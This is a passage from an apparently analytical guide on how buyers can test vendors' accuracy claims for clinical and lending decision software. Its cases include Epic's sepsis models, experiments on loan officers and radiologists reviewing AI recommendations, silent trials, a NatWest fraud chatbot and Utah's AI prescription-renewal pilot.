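Another team compared the Epic sepsis model's performance across nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Very sick patients may resemble sepsis patients even when they don't have sepsis. This is a problem for buyers, because hospitals with many sepsis cases have the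 most reason to want the model.

### Epic's reply

In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold. The company said a low threshold suits a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one with fewer false alarms. It also counted the 183 patients in the model's favour, because staff might otherwise have missed them.

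Epic is right that the best threshold depends on who receives the alerts, but the choice of threshold can't explain an AUC of 0.63, because the AUC doesn't depend on any threshold. A higher threshold would also have increased the share of sepsis cases missed, which was already two-thirds. In a separate comparison with older sepsis checklists, the model was more accurate at its highest scores but missed a larger share of cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*.

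Epic also said the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. But the original model had fixed coefficients, so a hospital could adjust the alert threshold and who got the alerts, but not how well the model ranked patients. If every hospital has to tune the model before it works, none can rely on the accuracy Epic measured elsewhere.

Epic had a better argument in the results from hospitals that used the alerts. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that after the timing study came out, Epic again pointed to organizations that had published good outcomes with the model. A model with a poor AUC might still save lives if it makes staff pay more attention to sepsis, but before-and-after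 comparisons can mislead. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues warn that staff who are looking harder for sepsis will also record milder cases. Those patients are less likely to die, so the death rate can fall even if the alerts help nobody.

Michigan's result was not an outlier. TechTarget describes a review of independent checks of Epic's prediction tools, published up to August 2025, that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results for the original model range from 0.47 to 0.83.

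### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It is a different type of model, and each health system can train it on local records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had all done so. To compare the sites, they found the cutoff score at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

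| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version. The results at Michigan and Oregon roughly matched that range, and those at the other two sites were higher. The new version also had a higher AUC than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

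The thresholds did not transfer nearly as well. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The AUC was also a poor guide to the workload. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was much rarer there than at Oregon, so a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis.

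A buyer could easily overlook the problem shown in the last column of the table. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of care if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour, before a blood count was back. If Michigan had counted them as misses, the model would have caught about 42% of its sepsis cases instead of 60%. There is a case for leaving these patients out, since no software could have given much early warning for people already that ill on arrival. But a hospital planning its staffing needs to know that almost a third of its sepsis patients may get no usable score beforehand.

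The alerts were also live during the test, which could have made the model look better than it was. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to do both could make a false alarm count as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, so the effect was probably small.

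Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern US, by recording the new version's scores without showing them to staff. They evaluated the same 198,494 encounters against three standard definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
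| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor that wanted to report the highest AUC would use the SEP-1 definition of sepsis. But at every threshold, a flagged patient was more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 definition, which included more than twice as many cases.

The choice of patients made an even larger difference. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 374 of those 135,163 patients had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. Such patients are easy to rank below someone who is seriously ill. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Both figures are accurate, but a hospital that wants alerts only for admitted patients should expect the lower one.

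Dutta and colleagues concluded that performance did not get worse when they counted only scores from before treatment. That was true for scores from before anyone ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But doctors also order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, and the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 with only scores from before that order.

An alert may come hours before the official onset of sepsis and still come after a good clinician would have started treatment. At a threshold of 9, the typical alert came 3.4 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose to start antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before that point. Sepsis is easier to spot in a written case than on a busy ward, so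 clinicians may start treatment later in practice.

### A sepsis alert for children

An independent check of a vendor's sepsis model for children shows how much measured performance depends on whether the test evaluates the alerts as staff receive them. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined the model in two children's emergency departments. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse's work and prompted clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", a quick meeting about the child. The researchers scored the model using the actual threshold and the time of the alert, and it performed substantially worse than the vendor had reported.

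The scoring method alone can cause such a drop. Suppose 100 children have sepsis and the model's score passes the threshold at some point for 80 of them, but for 20 of those 80 it first passes after a doctor has started treatment. A vendor that uses each child's highest score would report that the model catches 80% of cases, while a hospital that counts only alerts raised before treatment would report 60%.

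The alert may still have helped. After it was introduced, children with sepsis got their first intravenous fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, although this could just about be due to chance. The share of children who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could easily be due to chance. The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis also rose slightly, so the later group may have included milder cases.

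A model can fall short of the vendor's claim and still be worth having. Kshatri (2026) argues in *From AUC to Action* that emergency departments should judge sepsis alerts mainly by whether they safely change care, for example by getting the right antibiotics to patients sooner without overwhelming staff.

A children's model can also perform worse on a narrower group of patients. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model* tested a vendor's sepsis model on children who were on their way to intensive care and had received fluids but no antibiotics. The model had an AUC of only 0.575, compared with 0.818 for one the researchers had built. The comparison favours the researchers' model because they had trained it on exactly this kind of patient, whereas the vendor had presumably aimed at a broader group. But a hospital that bought the vendor's model to identify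 these children would have got predictions little better than chance.

### Products built on language models

A sepsis formula stays the same until the vendor releases a new one, but a product built on a language model can change whenever the vendor swaps the model or edits the prompt. Even within one model family, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano differed widely in how readily they escalated loan cases to humans.

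Claims about fairness are just as specific to the version tested. Name bias varied between the models that Roy and colleagues tested. A hiring vendor might truthfully report that changing applicants' names had no effect on its scores, but that result would be a poor guide to the product after the vendor switched models.

Trinh, Luu and colleagues found with OpenAI's Codex that instructions can matter as much as the model. If a hospital adds a line to the prompt asking for brief, reassuring replies, it is no longer using the product the vendor tested.

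Suppose a vendor reports that its triage chatbot recommended emergency care in 95% of a benchmark's emergencies. The people who built the benchmark chose those emergencies and the scoring rule, and either choice can determine the result, as it did in the tests of ChatGPT Health and similar chatbots. A benchmark that scores written replies also can't show whether the message reaches a nurse at the buyer's clinic, or how long it waits there.

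Default rates also change from year to year, as they did in Tiwari's LendingClub data, so a vendor's error rate from one year may not hold the next, even at the same lender with the same software.

### What to ask a vendor for

Each row of this table covers one way in which a true claim can fail at the buyer's site.

| What may differ | Evidence that it matters | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The revised sepsis model's AUC was 0.89 for all patients and 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department | Results for each test site and type of case, with the number of cases |
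| Outcome | The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis | The exact definition of a correct answer, the time limit for giving it, and every exclusion |
| Threshold | Catching 60% of cases took a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another | Counts of right and wrong decisions, automated and escalated, at several thresholds |
| Version | At the same four health systems, the AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one | The version and test date behind every figure, and notice before any change |
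| Instructions | New instructions raised Codex's success rate from 7% to 53% | The full prompt, answer format and settings from the test |
| Reviewer | Epic recommends different thresholds for rapid-response teams and ward staff | Who received the escalated cases, how many they got per day and how quickly they acted |

The request for a version and date matters because vendors' figures can be hard to pin down. Wong, Currey and colleagues give Epic's AUC for the revised model as 0.83 to 0.86, citing an online meeting with two Epic employees. Dutta and colleagues give it as 0.84 to 0.88. Both describe tests at three health systems. The gap is small, but a buyer needs a figure in writing to hold the vendor to it.

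Counts are more useful than percentages because a buyer can calculate other measures from them. The four counts in the Michigan table are enough to work out the alert rate, the miss rate and the number of evaluations per case, none of which can be worked out from an AUC alone.

A vendor may instead offer to disclose how the software works. Epic said in 2021 that administrators could see the model's full formula and that customers could find its accuracy measurements on a company website. This is more than many buyers will get, and it would let a hospital discover that antibiotics were among the inputs. But a hospital could not learn from the formula that the AUC on its own patients would be 0.63. An editorial published with the Michigan study suggested that developers of more complex models should either publish the models' performance, inputs and test settings or supply code and data on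 request, so that others can check whether the models work locally.

The buyer should also ask for the right to run its own test and publish the results. A vendor with several customers probably has results from several sites, so the buyer can ask for all of them, including the worst.

### When a vendor's evidence is good enough

Epic's claims for the revised model held at Mass General Brigham. The AUC was 0.89, compared with Epic's 0.84 to 0.88. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, 20% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with Epic's 14% to 20%. Dutta and colleagues used Epic's definition of sepsis and had trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters, which may explain the match. A hospital that does the same can reasonably expect a similar AUC but still has to find its own threshold.

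Evidence about fixed rules is the easiest to reuse. If a vendor has shown that its software refers every shop that gets more than half its revenue from alcohol to a human, an insurer doesn't need to test this again on hundreds of cases. It only needs to confirm that its own forms record alcohol sales in the same way.

For everything else, a buyer can treat the vendor's figure as a prediction and test it on a modest sample. Suppose a vendor claims that its trigger catches 95% of the loan applications that need an underwriter. The lender collects 100 such applications and decides in advance to reject the claim if the trigger misses ten or more. If the claim is true, the trigger has about a 3% chance of failing the test. If it catches only 85%, it has about a 94% chance of failing. But a trigger that catches 90%, and so misses twice as many cases as the vendor claims, would still pass about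 45% of the time. A sample of this size will expose a product that doesn't work at the buyer's site, but it can't confirm the exact figure.

Reports of failure generalize better than reports of success. ChatGPT Health, for example, usually failed to send the asthma patient with worrying measurements to the emergency department. A clinic considering the product can take this result seriously without knowing how common such patients are. The clinic can also test the current version on the same vignette in a few minutes, using its own prompt and answer format.

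## Experiments with the people who receive escalated cases

Escalating a case helps only if the person who receives it decides it better than the software would have. Reviewers can show automation bias, which means following a system's output against the evidence. For example, an underwriter might approve a loan because the software recommended it, even though the file shows that the applicant has just lost their job. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, called automation neglect, by giving a sound output too little weight.

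Most experiments on this give people the software's advice on an ordinary mix of cases rather than only the difficult ones that a trigger would escalate. They show how people use advice, but a deployer can't assume the results would be the same for escalated cases.

### Loan specialists and simplified scores

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, paid 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors to judge real applications from the lender Home Credit. Each application listed the loan size, the repayments, three credit scores and the applicant's age, income and time in their current job. The participants earned 10 cents each time they approved someone who had repaid on time or refused someone who hadn't.

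Dreyfuss and Hoong also trained a statistical model on Home Credit's records to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying. Every specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw only the application, and in another they also saw the model's estimate as a number from 0 to 100. In the other three they saw whether the estimate was above or below a fixed cutoff, but not the number itself.

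Replacing a detailed score with a few broad categories is called coarsening. It could help even though it discards information. Suppose a specialist reads an application and doubts that the applicant will repay, but the model's estimate is 55. The specialist trusts their own reading more than the number and refuses the loan. If the specialist sees only "above 50", the applicant is grouped with others whose estimates are 80 or 95. That is stronger evidence that the applicant will repay than a 55, so the specialist may approve the loan.

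| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The estimate, from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70 | 66.6% |

The message with the line at 50 beat unaided judgement by 6 percentage points and the full score by 4. The 4-point gain has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and it shrinks to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications appeared in each condition. The specialists also took 42.6 seconds per application, about 3 seconds less than with the full score. Most of the improvement came from approving creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have refused.

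Where the line was drawn mattered as much as how simple the message was. With a line at 70, "below 70" covers both applicants who will probably default and applicants with a 65% chance of repaying, so the message is a poor guide to either. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that the categories mortgage software returns, such as Freddie Mac's "Caution", are also coarsened signals. An underwriter who sees only the category relies on the vendor to have drawn the line in a useful place.

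Two figures that aren't in the table should worry a lender more. Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, so the unaided specialists barely improved on having no information. Following the model on every application would have been right 82% of the time. Even with the best message, a lender that escalated these applications to the specialists would have made more mistakes than if it had let the model decide.

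That result depends on the design. The model had all the information the specialists had, and their impressions added nothing to its predictions, so the best possible reviewer would always have followed them. The specialists' main fault was therefore automation neglect. Where the software is often wrong, a message that makes people follow it more closely could do harm. The line at 50 also suits an experiment in which both kinds of mistake cost 10 cents. If a lender loses four times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, it should approve only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so the line should move.

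### Differences between specialists

Men and women were about equally accurate without help. The message with the line at 50 raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6. The gap between those gains is 6.9 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points, calculated roughly from the number of decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong compared the specialists on several traits, so a gap this large could easily appear by chance in at least one of the comparisons.

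The difference by experience makes more sense. Without help, the less experienced specialists were 8 points less accurate than the others, but they gained more from the model, which closed about half the gap. Specialists gained 7.4 points from the simplified message if they believed they had little knowledge that the model lacked, and 4.2 points otherwise. A lender that sends its hardest files to its most senior underwriters may therefore be sending them to the people its software influences least. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether those underwriters really have knowledge that the software lacks or only believe they do.

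At the end, 69 specialists chose the full score for further cases, 45 chose a simplified message and 35 chose no help. Of the specialists who had scored best without the model, 57% chose no help. But ten decisions per condition are far too few to identify anyone's best format, because a specialist who is right 70% of the time will often get only five or six out of ten right.

Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that giving each specialist a personal line, based on their past decisions, would add another 2.5 points on average. They registered a second experiment to test this (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*). They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan specialists, use a first round of decisions to set the personal lines, and then give those lines to a randomly chosen half of the specialists in a second round. The registry entry has no results.

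### When reviewers correct the software

Field experiments with lenders give a more favourable picture of human review. In Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), *The Power of Disagreement*, loan evaluators worked with an algorithm's recommendations in four conditions. They had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and they either saw the algorithm's reasons or didn't. The combined decisions were better than those made by people alone or by the algorithm alone.

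In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu of Arizona State University said that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which an evaluator corrected a mistake. Evaluators were especially good at this when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. A recommendation to refuse a loan might come with factors that mostly favour the applicant. Too much disagreement made the decisions worse.

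The researchers varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons, although ASU News describes the evaluators as having been encouraged to question it. Seeing the reasons hardly changed how often people disagreed with the algorithm, but it changed which recommendations they overrode, and those overrides were more often right. Lu said that wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in approvals of people who later defaulted. A small rise could still have gone undetected.

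In an earlier experiment with an Asian microloan company, *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Yingjie Zhang found that people improved on the algorithm only when they had both extensive information and the algorithm's explanations. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives the default rates when about 70 pieces of information were available on each applicant, including shopping habits and phone use: 10.6% for loans chosen by people alone, 5.2% for the algorithm alone, and 3.1% for people who also saw the algorithm's explanations.

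A default rate doesn't show how many good applicants a reviewer turned away. Suppose the software would approve 600 applicants, of whom 31 would default (5.2%). A reviewer refuses 100 of the 600, including 15 of the future defaulters. The default rate falls to 16 in 500, or 3.2%, but 85 people who would have repaid are refused a loan. A lender therefore needs to count both the defaulters it approves and the good applicants it refuses, as Wang and colleagues did.

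Other field evidence also suggests that people can add something to an algorithm's decisions. *Second Opinions* studies LendingClub, which picked some borrowers at random for verification, allowing a person to review the algorithm's pricing. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles, those whom a person reviewed paid higher interest rates, and the reviewers' changes helped predict who would default, beyond what the algorithm had predicted. Random selection makes the comparison fair, but it also means that the reviewers received ordinary cases instead of the ones the algorithm was unsure about. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a banker at a large European savings bank the final say over AI investment advice did not lower the quality of the advice.

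### Loan officers with the final say

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let an AI system decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back. The system now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, then decides.

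The sample consists of 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI's recommendations. But the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. The officers also lent at lower rates and for longer than the AI recommended, and their average loan was 27% larger.

No applicants received loans on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues calculate the outcomes for the comparison group. They assume that each borrower would have been equally likely to default under either set of terms. Liu (2026), discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, calls this the most troubling assumption. Suppose the AI recommends lending 100,000 yuan, the officer lends 160,000, and the borrower can't keep up with the larger repayments. Under this assumption, the smaller loan would have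 failed too, so the calculation counts the extra money lost against the officer, but not the default itself.

The study can't show whether officers reduced defaults or wrongful refusals. Very few borrowers failed to repay their principal, partly because the company pursues debts aggressively, and privacy rules prevent it from keeping records of rejected applicants. Liu suggests at least counting how often officers reject someone the AI approved. If they do so less than 5% of the time, the missing cases matter little, but at 20% to 30% they could change the conclusions.

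Loan officers added more value when they noted information that the system lacked, such as the prospects of the business or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse at the busiest hours and on working days around national holidays, which Chen and colleagues take as signs of fatigue. These are correlations, and busy periods may bring different applicants. Still, a lender that escalates cases in bursts has reason to check the decisions its underwriters make at the busiest times.

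In July 2024 the company began to judge its officers partly on the quality of their loans. Afterwards, the information the officers gathered added more value and their conflicts of interest did less harm, but their overconfidence and fatigue seemed to do more harm. One officer told the researchers that, after more than ten years' experience, "we have better judgement than the model."

Chen and colleagues also describe a randomised experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) with companies that sell to customers on credit. All the companies saw recommendations from an automated system, but half had extra freedom to depart from them. Those with more freedom reduced their credit risk more on average. Because the experiment had an actual comparison group, its result is stronger evidence that discretion can help, although short-term trade credit is not the same as a loan.

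### Recruiters and radiologists

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which people put in less effort as an AI system improves, so a very good system may lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. Suppose a hiring tool judges 85% of applicants correctly, and recruiters, who know it makes mistakes, catch half of its errors. Together they are right 92.5% of the time. If the employer switches to a tool that is right 92% of the time and the recruiters stop checking, overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point even though the software is much better.

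Dell'Acqua designed an experiment to test this prediction with 181 professional recruiters and 44 résumés. It examined the quality of the AI and the recruiters' attention, but not discrimination, so an employer that wants to know whether its recruiters would follow a biased tool's recommendations has to test that separately. It could give two groups of recruiters the same résumés, show one group recommendations that favour men and the other recommendations that favour women, and compare whom each group invites to interview.

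*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI predictions help radiologists. The experiment used 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. On average, the clinical history improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not.

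Agarwal and colleagues also measured two errors in how radiologists combined the evidence. One was automation neglect, and the other was treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. If a radiologist notices a faint shadow and the AI flags the same shadow, that is weaker evidence of disease than two unrelated signs.

The experiment did not plant wrong predictions, so it can't show how often a radiologist would follow one. An average effect of zero could mean that the predictions made no difference, or that they helped when they were right and did as much harm when they were wrong. To tell which, a hospital has to score the cases with right predictions separately from the cases with wrong ones.

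### Why an override rate is ambiguous

Vendors and deployers sometimes cite reviewers' override rates as evidence that human review works. Suppose two underwriters each decide 1,000 applications, and the software's recommendation is wrong on 100 of them.

| | Underwriter A | Underwriter B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 80 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 20 | 90 |
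| Mistakes in the final decisions | 40 | 180 |

Both underwriters have an override rate of 10%, but underwriter A removes more than half of the software's mistakes, while underwriter B makes nearly twice as many as the software would have made alone. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this in their experiment, where seeing the algorithm's reasons improved the overrides without making them much more frequent.

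A rate near zero could also mean either that the software is nearly always right or that nobody is reading the files. A falling rate could reflect better software, growing trust or a longer queue.

A tester should instead measure override accuracy, which is the share of overrides that correct a mistake. It is 80% for underwriter A and 10% for underwriter B. For yes-or-no decisions where both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overriding does more good than harm if this share is above half. The tester should also report the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrected, because someone who makes a single, correct override has an override accuracy of 100% but misses the other 99 mistakes.

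### Testing reviewers before launch

To measure either figure, the tester needs cases with trustworthy reference labels, including some where the recommendation is wrong. One way to ensure this is to seed errors, which means mixing in cases the tester knows have wrong recommendations. The best source is mistakes the software actually made on old cases, because invented ones may be too obvious. The set should include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, since a reviewer may catch one kind and miss the other.

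Seeded errors should be about as common as real ones. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, warns that people may rely less on a decision aid if it raises more false alarms. If every third file contains an absurd recommendation, underwriters will soon distrust all the recommendations, and the test will overstate how vigilant they are at work.

An experiment with a realistic error rate needs many files. If a lender makes 4% of the recommendations wrong, it needs 1,000 files to include 40 errors. If the underwriters catch 30 of those errors, their true detection rate could be from about 59% to 87%. A lender will usually have to combine results from several underwriters to cover 1,000 files, so the experiment can estimate the team's detection rate but provides little information about any one underwriter's.

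A reviewer's failure to catch the software's error doesn't prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the software. The tester can check by hiding the software's output on a random share of the cases. The table shows invented results for a lender whose software is correct on about 75% of the escalated applications.

| | Correct decisions with the recommendation shown | Correct decisions with it hidden |
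|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | 96% | 82% |
| **Software wrong** | 44% | 74% |
| **All escalated applications** | 83% | 80% |

Showing underwriters the software's recommendation makes them 30 points less accurate on the cases it gets wrong, a drop that measures automation bias. Their overall accuracy still rises by 3 points, so the lender might miss the bias if it checked only that figure.

Whether the recommendation helps therefore depends on how often the software is right about the cases it escalates. If its accuracy on them were 60% and the underwriters behaved the same way, they would be right 75% of the time with the recommendation and 79% without it. The recommendation would help only if the software's accuracy on these cases were above about 68%. A good trigger picks out the cases that the software is likely to get wrong, so a recommendation that helps with ordinary applications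 can do harm on escalated ones. In that case, the lender could pass on the file and the reason for the escalation without the recommendation.

The lender should also record what the software would have decided. In the table, the underwriters scored 83% and the software alone scored 75%, so escalation improves these decisions. In the loan-specialist experiment, the software alone did better than the reviewers. The lender can then use the measured error rate instead of a guess in the rule for when to escalate.

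Each reviewer should see some cases with the output and some without, so that a difference in skill between two groups doesn't look like an effect of the software. The same application should go to different reviewers in the two conditions, since reviewers will remember an application they have already decided. Fifty wrong recommendations in each condition are enough to detect a 30-point drop, but detecting a 10-point drop reliably would take more than 300.

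The workload has to be realistic as well. If the lender expects each underwriter to receive 40 escalated files a day, a test with ten files on a quiet morning will probably overstate their accuracy. The lender could randomly assign some days a normal load and others a heavy one, and compare the results. The test should use the expected mix of difficult cases, and the underwriters should keep their other duties during it.

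Reviewers also need whatever information they would have at work. The Chinese loan officers added value partly through what they learned in meetings with applicants, which a test on paper files would not measure. Reviewers can't phone the applicant when an application is old or invented, so the tester can have a colleague answer from a script, as in the proposed tests of triage chatbots. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones.

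### How far paid experiments speak for daily work

A paid experiment can isolate a cause, such as the format of a score, because the researchers control what each person sees and know the right answers. It is less reliable for estimating how large the effect would be at work. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment spent about an hour on a survey, couldn't ask the applicant anything, and lost 10 cents when they were wrong. Underwriters who approve a bad loan may have to explain it to a manager, so they may read files more closely or refuse doubtful applicants.

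*Discretion in the Loop* argues that experiments with crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, often fail to capture what real decision-makers know and how their institutions work. Dreyfuss and Hoong largely avoided this problem by requiring at least a year's experience in lending. About a quarter of their specialists came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, but the main results held when they were excluded.

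Some influences hardly arise in an experiment. The loan officers in China had targets for the number of loans they approved, and some came from the same town as the borrower. A nurse may also stop reading carefully out of habit after seeing the software rate 500 messages correctly, and a one-hour test with 60 messages won't reveal that.

Field experiments include these pressures, but they usually can't plant serious errors, because a real applicant or patient would suffer if the reviewer missed one. A deployer can test its own staff in conditions closer to daily work by mixing already decided cases into their queue during normal shifts, with a safeguard that stops any new decision on those cases from taking effect.

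## Silent trials, staged release and monitoring

A trigger can pass its test on old cases, and reviewers can catch planted errors, before the two have worked together on live cases. A deployer can introduce the system in stages, with each stage giving the system more control over what happens to people.

| Step | Whose decision takes effect | What the deployer can learn that it couldn't before |
|---|---|---|
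| Silent trial | Staff, who don't see the system's output | How often the system would escalate live cases, and when |
| Review of every case before action | A reviewer, who sees the output | How reviewers and users respond to the system |
| Review of every case after action | The system, unless it escalates | What happens to people when nobody checks first |
| Review of a sample | The system, unless it escalates | Whether the process holds up at full volume |
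| Routine monitoring | The system, unless it escalates | Whether performance changes over months or years |

### Running the system in silence

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the system processes live cases but the people deciding them never see its output. Suppose the lender whose trigger escalated 12.6% of 10,000 old applications runs the system silently for a month, and the trigger escalates 23% of new applications. The rate is higher because many brokers send bank statements as phone photos that the software can't read, whereas the old files contained typed figures. The underwriters can handle only 13%, so a launch would have created a backlog. The lender can now fix the problem before any applicant has to wait.

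A silent trial also keeps the system from influencing the answers it is scored against. The test of the revised sepsis model at Mass General Brigham had this advantage, but Dutta and colleagues could measure only how early each alert would have come, not whether a nurse would have acted on it.

A silent trial can show that the software and the underwriter disagree, but not which decision was right. If the software would approve a loan that the underwriter refused, there is no repayment record to check, so someone still has to reread the file without knowing which decision came from the software.

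Chatbots are harder to test this way, because what a customer types next depends on what the chatbot just asked. A chatbot could read along while an employee talks to the customer and record when it would have handed the case over. But that would only test it on conversations led by an employee, and the conversation might have gone worse if the chatbot had asked the questions.

### A bank's agent before live use

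Researchers at the British bank NatWest used simulated customers instead. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for people reporting fraud, scams or disputed payments. It asks questions, classifies the case and routes the customer to a specialist team. A separate component, also a language model, checks for signs that the automated chat should end, for example because the customer seems vulnerable. It then directs the customer to a more suitable channel, such as a specialist team's phone line.

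The bank had no labelled chat logs, so the researchers used language models to simulate customers from old phone transcripts and case records. On about 3,000 of these synthetic cases, the best model, GPT-5, improved classification accuracy by 30.6% over the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's experts tested the chatbot over three rounds, the gain was 16%. Real people may be harder to classify than simulated ones, though the cases and the model may also have differed between the two tests.

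Atreya and colleagues report that the handoff component's precision and recall both exceeded 90%. They measured this with a set of trigger phrases, which probably makes the task easier than live use. A customer who writes "I can't cope with this" is easier to spot than one whose replies get shorter. They don't give the number of handoff tests. If the component caught 18 of 20 cases, its true recall could be from 68% to 99%. If it caught 180 of 200, the range would be 85% to 94%.

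They then checked whether another model, GPT-4.1, could rate conversations in place of the experts. It agreed with human raters 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and on whether the customer would be frustrated. The ratings were yes or no, so random guessing would produce 50% agreement. A bank that relied on GPT-4.1's ratings after launch could miss many conversations in which an upset customer should have reached a person sooner. The researchers suggest that people may need to check emotionally difficult cases.

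NatWest's team tested its own system. The paper calls the agent "deployed", but all the results come from tests outside live use.

### Utah's staged release

Utah is piloting an AI from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. The pilot is live, and the plan is to reduce human review step by step. Patients prove their identity, photograph a pill bottle or label, and answer questions about things like side effects and other medicines. The AI then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a physician.

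The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's proposal cites as evidence a study of 500 urgent-care encounters, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both of the company's chief executives co-wrote the study. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is also a different task from noticing that an old prescription no longer suits the patient, so the pilot had to produce its own evidence.

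Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review the renewal recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Physicians agreed with 69% of the clinical escalations and called the rest overly cautious.

If all the escalations were clinical, 100 requests would split into about 66 renewals the physician accepted, 6 where the physician wanted more information, 19 justified escalations and 9 needless ones. If the 6 are counted as cases that should have been escalated, the trigger's recall was about 75% and its precision 69%.

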